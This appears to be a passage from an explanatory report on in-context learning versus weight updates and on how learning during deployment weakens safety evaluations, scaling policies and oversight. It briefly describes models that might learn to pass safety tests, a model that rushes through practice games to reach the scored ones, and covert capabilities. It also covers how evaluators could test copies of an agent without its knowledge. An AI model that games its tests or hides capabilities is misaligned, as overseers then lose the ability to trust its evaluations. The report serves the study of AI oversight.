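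The rehearsed model, with three billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention. It was 2.7 times as fast, because the computation needed for each new token does not rise with the length of the text. How much it could store depended on how many layers the software updated. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve worked about as well.

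But the updated model was poor at exact recall. It found the pass key in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time and the random identifier 3% of the time. A model with the same 8,000-token window and no updates scored 7% and 5%. The window covers 8/128 of the text, or about 6%, so a model that remembered nothing outside it would get roughly these scores. The updates helped predict the next word, presumably by capturing the book's subject or style, but did not measurably improve recall of a single fact. An agent that learned this way might become familiar with a shop's database and still forget that electronics prices are in cents.

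A related idea is to turn attention's own memory into weights. Ordinary attention stores a separate key and value for every token. In the parametric version, called key-value binding, a small network learns to produce each value from its key by minimising

‖g(k; W) − v‖²,

where g is the network and W its weights. Its size stays the same however long the text gets, but similar keys can overwrite each other's values.

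Suppose the network just multiplies a key of two numbers by two weights. With the weights (2, 0), it correctly gives the value 2 for the key (1, 0). The next key is (0.8, 0.6), and its value should be 0, but the network gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A full correction changes the weights to

(2, 0) − 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.72, −0.96).

The new key now gives 0, but the old one gives 0.72 instead of 2. An ordinary cache would have kept both. In the pass-key test with 128,000 tokens, a model with key-value binding scored 1%.

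### Preparing a document in advance

If many people will ask about the same document, a developer can train on it before the first question arrives. *Cartridges* keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a set of keys and values for the document, which the model then attends to in place of the text.

The training material comes from what *Cartridges* calls self-study, in which a model generates conversations about the document. Some of the test questions ask for short facts that only the document contains, such as a date or a name. Others also require outside knowledge, such as when the companies that the document lists as acquired were founded. To answer these, the model has to use a fact as well as repeat it, and ordinary fine-tuning fell short at this in the experiments with celebrities.

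Self-distillation moves the effect of a context into the model's own weights. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher reads the context C along with the question x, while the student sees only the question. Training changes the student's weights until, for a wide range of questions,

p(y | x; θ′) ≈ p(y | x, C; θ).

The equation from Dherin and colleagues allows a different weight change for every question. Self-distillation uses a single change for all of them, so it can only be approximate. Lampinen and colleagues used a closely related method, fine-tuning Gemini on inferences that a model had drawn in context, and their results are good evidence that the approach can work for facts.

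| Method | What changes | When | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Only the context | While reading | Everything outside the window |
| Query-only training | The query matrices | After reading, before answering | The update itself, once the weights are reset |
| End-to-end test-time training | MLPs in a quarter of the layers | After every 1,000 tokens | Exact details from outside the window |
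| Key-value binding | A small network in each layer | While reading | Values whose keys resemble later ones |
| Cartridges | Keys and values for one document | Once, before use | Details that the training material missed |
| Self-distillation | The model's weights | Between uses | The same details, and possibly older knowledge |

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning costs money once, while a long context costs money with every call. The number of calls at which the two routes cost the same is

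N = (F − R) / (c − s),

where F is the cost of fine-tuning, R is the cost of reading the context for the first time, c is the cost of rereading it from the cache, and s is any extra charge per call for using a fine-tuned model.

Prices differ between providers and change often, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose the context is a manual of 100,000 tokens. Fresh input costs $3 per million tokens, cached input costs $0.30 and training costs $10. The first reading then costs $0.30 and each later one $0.03. Training on the manual three times means processing 300,000 tokens, which costs $3. With no extra charge per call,

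N = (3.00 − 0.30) / 0.03 = 90.

But fine-tuning on the manual alone may not be enough, because the model might recall its facts in only one direction. If the developer adds rephrasings and inferences that make the training text ten times as long, training costs $30 and the break-even point rises to 990 calls. These figures exclude the cost of writing the extra text. An extra charge of one cent per call would raise the break-even point to 1,485 calls.

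The result also depends on how often people use the manual. A provider may delete the cache after a period without calls. If that happened before every call, each call would cost the full $0.30, and even the $30 training run would recover its cost after 100 calls. But if the manual changes every week, the developer has to pay for training each time. A developer with its own hardware may also save less from training than these prices suggest, since Xiao and colleagues found that a cache of 90,000 tokens made answers only about 30% slower.

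This calculation leaves out the value of permanence. A model loses what it learned in context when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Notes can outlast the conversation, and they have some advantages over trained weights. Dorovatas and colleagues point out that text works with any model and that deleting one item leaves the others intact. In a network, many memories share the same weights, so removing one can damage others. A developer who switches models can keep the notes but has to repeat the fine-tuning.

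### Whether agents need to update their weights

Continual learning means learning from experience for as long as a system is in use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became the best-known critic of AI's weakness at this with *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), where he called the weakness a huge bottleneck. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

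Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the criticism in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that broad training already gives models more knowledge than any person has, and that they can learn the rest in context, since a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He described learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job, but thought that broad training and in-context learning together might be enough for AI that matches a "country of geniuses". Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

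Patel gave the example of video editors, who spend months learning what an audience likes and which trade-offs their employer prefers. Language models could pick the best clips from a transcript fairly well, but Patel had found no way to help them get better at it over time, as an employee would. Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain that a model hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel attributed this to the code, which serves as a written memory that most jobs lack. Amodei thought this supported the case for context, because a model that reads the code learns in minutes what takes a new employee months.

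Both have a point, because the jobs differ in how much of the necessary knowledge is written down. On Continual Learning Bench, agents gained most when their history contained facts they could reuse, and little when they had to infer a pattern from noisy results, as in poker. Knowledge of a codebase consists mostly of reusable facts, but an agent would mostly have to infer an employer's taste. A longer context would hold more of the editor's past cuts and the employer's reactions to them, but this evidence suggests the agent would have trouble working out the preferences behind them.

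Context length is also an obstacle. Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm* presents the argument that a context window might one day hold an employee's first six months. At 50,000 tokens an hour, the rate assumed earlier for a long task, six months of full-time work comes to about 52 million tokens. Based on the cache size Xiao and colleagues give for Llama-3.1-8B, storing the keys and values for those tokens would take about 6,400 gigabytes, 400 times as much as the model's weights take at two bytes each. Other designs need less memory, and much of the record would not be worth keeping.

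Amodei regards long contexts as an engineering problem and suspects that models get worse at great lengths when their developers have trained them on shorter ones. The pass-key results fit this, since Tandon and colleagues trained their models at the full length of 128,000 tokens, and ordinary attention retrieved the pass key almost perfectly. But that is an easy task. Results from Bansal and colleagues suggest that finding one faulty line among thousands of similar ones is harder, and they did not test whether more training at great lengths would solve this.

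The dispute also concerns what training is for. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) notes that whole companies exist to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, and argues that this would be pointless if models were close to learning as people do. Amodei answered that practising many tasks is meant to make a model better at tasks it never practised, just as broad pre-training worked better than training on a narrow range of text.

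The experiments with small models partly support this. Training on eleven languages and dialects helped models use a dictionary for Kalamang, and training on artificial tables carried over to real ones. But each improvement was limited to one type of task. Vintix II needed new input and output layers before it could be applied to a completely new domain.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, having previously thought it was most of a decade away. Patel still thinks models lack something, but moved the date forward because AI may soon automate AI research, which could then supply what is missing. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace a video editor.

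One test from that discussion is how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, which Patel calls one of the key differences between people and current AI. On ARC-AGI-3, this difference had largely disappeared two months earlier, when GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human. But those games take people only minutes. In Earthborne Rangers, which takes many hours, the first models to improve substantially with practice appeared only recently. The models did not update their weights in either case, so both results support Amodei's view that context can go further than it had by early 2026, but they don't show whether it can replace months on the job.

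### Fast learning in context, slow learning in the weights

Dorovatas and colleagues propose combining the two routes in a system with three parts. A working memory holds what the model needs right now, a long-term memory stores experiences and facts, and the core model supplies general skills. While working, the system learns only through its memories. Occasionally, when idle, it replays what it has stored and trains the most useful parts into the core model. The design resembles a well-known theory of the brain, in which the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex slowly extracts general knowledge from them.

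They argue that rare updates would reduce forgetting but not eliminate it. But a core model that never changed could not adapt when its work changed fundamentally, and its memory would either keep growing or lose important information through compression.

Dorovatas and colleagues proposed this system but did not build it. The closest experimental support comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who had a model draw inferences in context and then trained those inferences into its weights. In several tests, this worked better than either context or ordinary fine-tuning alone. But they ran this cycle only once, with facts that did not change. The proposed system would have to repeat the cycle for months without losing older skills, which proved difficult in earlier research on continual learning.

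The experiments so far suggest a division between context and training similar to the one in the proposal. Context has supplied the names of categories, the vocabulary of Kalamang, the meaning of a database's columns, the order of actions in a simulated home and the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. It has also let models combine this knowledge in new ways, as in the reversals and syllogisms. Most of what context has supplied is facts and rules that a model can state briefly and apply with skills it already has.

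Training has been necessary where the model lacked a good method for using the material in its context. Qwen-2.5-7B learned little from tables of numbers until Dong and colleagues trained it on millions of artificial tables. Networks trained on records of exploration learned to explore by trial and error, while ordinary language models made little use of the rewards in their context. A small network reached expert play in Slay the Spire after 13.8 million games. These results don't prove that context can never supply such skills, and recent progress at Earthborne Rangers suggests that it may yet supply some of them.

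Keeping good notes may be another skill that needs training. Dorovatas and colleagues distinguish between fixed rules for what an agent stores, retrieves and deletes, such as discarding the oldest entries, and policies that the agent learns. Such policies are hard to learn because a note may become useful only many hours after the agent wrote it, and a reward at the end of the task doesn't show which notes helped. Better notes could still help a lot, since GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes than when the software preserved its reasoning.

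## Judging a system that can learn during the task

A low score on a test at release may understate what a model can do two days into a task, when its context holds its notes and earlier attempts. As Epoch AI pointed out, this makes dangerous capabilities harder to rule out beforehand.

### Tests that assume a fixed model

In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan (2026) argues that many methods of safety testing assume a model that doesn't change. One of her examples is the model card or system card, in which a developer reports a new model's results on benchmarks and in red-teaming, where people try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the model keeps changing after release, these results may no longer hold, and current tests are too expensive to repeat continually. Repeated testing could also make the results less reliable, because a model that learns from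 everything it does might learn to pass the tests.

Chan writes mainly about models that update their weights during use, though she counts in-context learning as a weak form of the same thing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) separates the two more sharply. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights as users accept or reject its suggestions. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, without anyone intending it. According to the Initiative, the evaluation would remain valid until the developer's next update if the weights were frozen.

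An evaluation of a model with frozen weights covers only the situations the evaluators tested. Frozen weights fix the function p(y | x, C; θ), but an agent three days into a task has a context C that no evaluator has tried. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly with the harness, although its weights stayed the same. Still, the error from relying on the earlier evaluation may often be small. On Continual Learning Bench, experience gave the best system only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

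### One weak step out of three

Even learning a single thing can make a big difference when a task has several necessary steps. Suppose an agent succeeds at the first two steps 90% of the time each and at the third only 20% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162, or about 0.16.

If practice raises the last rate to 0.6, the result is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486, or about 0.49.

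Getting better at one step has made the agent three times as likely to succeed. If it had perfected the first step instead, its chance of success would have risen only to 0.18.

The calculation assumes that each rate holds whenever the earlier steps have succeeded, and that the agent retains what it learned. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent finds out whether an attempt worked and that failed attempts do little harm. Without useful feedback, the third rate would probably stay near 0.2. If the agent needs five failed attempts to learn the step, and each has a 10% chance of ending the project for good, it gets through its practice only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Its overall chance of success then falls from 0.49 to 0.59 × 0.49 ≈ 0.29.

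If failed attempts carry no penalty, an agent may not need to learn to succeed. Four independent attempts at the whole task, each with a 16.2% chance of success, produce at least one success 1 − 0.838⁴ ≈ 51% of the time. A test should therefore measure repetition and learning separately. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy history that by October 2024 some of its evaluations had lacked even basic techniques such as best-of-N, which repeats a task and takes the best attempt. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

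Whether practice can fix a weak step also depends on why the step is weak. In the experiments so far, agents were good at picking up missing facts and rules, but learned little when they had to infer a general pattern from noisy results. Recent evaluations describe weaknesses that look more like the second kind. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 still shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

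A few hours of practice probably won't fix such weaknesses. But in July 2026, poor tactical judgement also limited models in Earthborne Rangers, and within months some models were improving substantially with practice.

### A test that includes practice

A test that allows for learning could use tasks in an unfamiliar software system, with new cases kept back for scoring. The evaluators would run the same model under several conditions. The scores in this example are invented:

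| What the agent gets | Score on new cases |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 10% |
| Manuals that it could have found itself | 16% |
| Manuals and unscored practice on unrelated tasks | 20% |
| Manuals and unscored practice on related tasks | 30% |
| Manuals and an expert's written lessons | 49% |

Here the manuals add 6 points and related practice adds another 14. Unrelated practice adds 4 instead of 14, so about 10 points come from what the agent learned about this system. The expert's lessons help even more, so the agent can use better lessons than the ones it worked out itself. This matters for safety because once a person has written such lessons, any number of agents can read them.

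The practice should be unscored so that the agent can experiment without hurting its score, and it should provide the same feedback as real use. Every condition needs the same number of scored attempts, because the best of five attempts will usually beat the best of two by luck alone. Epoch AI's board-game test already has several of these features.

The evaluators should repeat the comparison with different harnesses and context limits. For a judgement about safety, the best combination matters more than the average, since users will look for the setup that works best. But the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck, so they should rerun that combination before reporting its score.

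Such a test takes time, which evaluators often lack. METR (2026) had 10 business days to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported observations about an early snapshot of the model. The observations were from 23 September, almost seven weeks before METR published its summary. Evaluators can run many agents at once, but each agent has to practise one step after another, so in two weeks they can't observe what an agent would do in its fifth week of work. If an agent's score is still rising when the test ends, the result is only a lower bound.

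The tasks also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but would have needed more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

### If practice makes no difference

A model that can learn may still get flat scores if it doesn't practise properly. When Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro play a game 30 times, the model ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to get to the ones that counted. Evaluators should therefore read the practice records as well as the scores.

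There may also be too few runs. An agent that fails all 10 scored runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 failures the limit is about 10%, and after 100 it is about 3%. These figures assume the runs are independent. Ten attempts by one agent that has written a bad rule into its notes give less information than ten attempts by agents that practised separately.

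Comparing the conditions helps to explain a null result. If an expert's lessons raise the score but practice doesn't, the agent can use lessons that it can't yet work out for itself. Epoch AI suggested that models might go through such a period. When only the expert's lessons help, the null result is not very reassuring, because someone else could supply the lessons. If neither practice nor good lessons help, that is better evidence that the model can't acquire the ability in context.

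Even then, a different setup might work better. In July, Epoch AI listed changes it still wanted to try, including more tools, other harnesses, teams of agents and records of expert play. Its informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex had brought no significant improvement. A null result applies only to the model, harness, context limit and amount of practice tested, so evaluators should report all of these with it. The result can also become outdated within months, as the July one did.

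### What safety policies cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets thresholds based on what AI systems can do. For example, models would cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. On a natural reading, this applies whether a model gets the ability from its weights or from its notes, though the cost of practice would count towards the limit.

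The policy's timetable is less suited to learning during use. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The policy's main text doesn't require a similar analysis when a public model turns out to learn much more in use than expected from testing. Anthropic would have to cover that in its next regular report, which could be up to six months later.

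The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has four headings for limitations. They include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that capabilities change suddenly with scale. None of the headings mentions learning during use.

A large safety margin can allow for some unmeasured learning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. An earlier version called for a sixfold buffer for further scaling, but Anthropic found that it could not predict such buffers with confidence using its techniques. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". As models approach a threshold, the margin shrinks,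 and evaluators need to know how much a model could still learn.

METR used a different kind of margin for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated six months ahead from the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held, though it could not rule out a break in the trend. This margin was meant to cover progress in later models, not one model's learning during a task.

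System cards cover some longer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of multi-turn conversations and of the model working as an agent in Claude Code. According to Mowshowitz, the Mythos 5.2 system card describes experts working with the model on difficult scientific tasks for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' submissions without the model would take 15 working days.

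The experts' results include whatever Mythos 5.2 learned from its context during those hours, but they don't show how much it learned. The teams also had significant trouble with the products and tools around the model, so better ones might have produced better results. Mowshowitz doubts that such trials would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Developers can already measure how much memory helps a model when they want to show that the model is useful. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that notes saved in files improved the model's play at Slay the Spire three times as much as they had improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Tests for dangerous capabilities could also compare a model's performance with and without notes.

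### Reading and deleting what an agent learned

Learning in context is in some ways safer than learning in the weights. An agent's notes and records of its attempts are mostly ordinary text, so people can read them and delete anything harmful. The Oxford initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Changing the weights can also undo earlier safety training, and Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore favours methods that would shift learning towards text.

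When a model learns only in context, it is easier to keep it from learning from the tests. Evaluators can copy an agent's notes and history into a second instance of the same model, test that instance and then delete it, so the working agent never sees the test. With a complete log, they could do this for any point in a long task.

The Oxford initiative proposes similar logs for models that update their weights, and limits on how far a model may drift before someone must retest it. For an agent that learns in context, the operator could retest a copy after a fixed number of hours or whenever the agent's notes change substantially.

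Chan also suggests testing for behavior that should stay the same. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws have changed. An agent that refuses a dangerous request on its first day should still refuse it after a week of work. Such tests don't require a complete list of right answers. But Chan notes that researchers have not yet applied them to models that learn continually, and she doubts they would be enough.

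People who can read an agent's notes may still be unable to predict what it will do with them. The same notes can lead to different behaviour in different models. Some methods, such as test-time training, store lessons as numbers instead of text. Deleting a lesson reliably means deleting every copy, including those in shared memories and in programs the agent has written. If the developer has already trained a model on the records, deleting them won't remove what that model learned.
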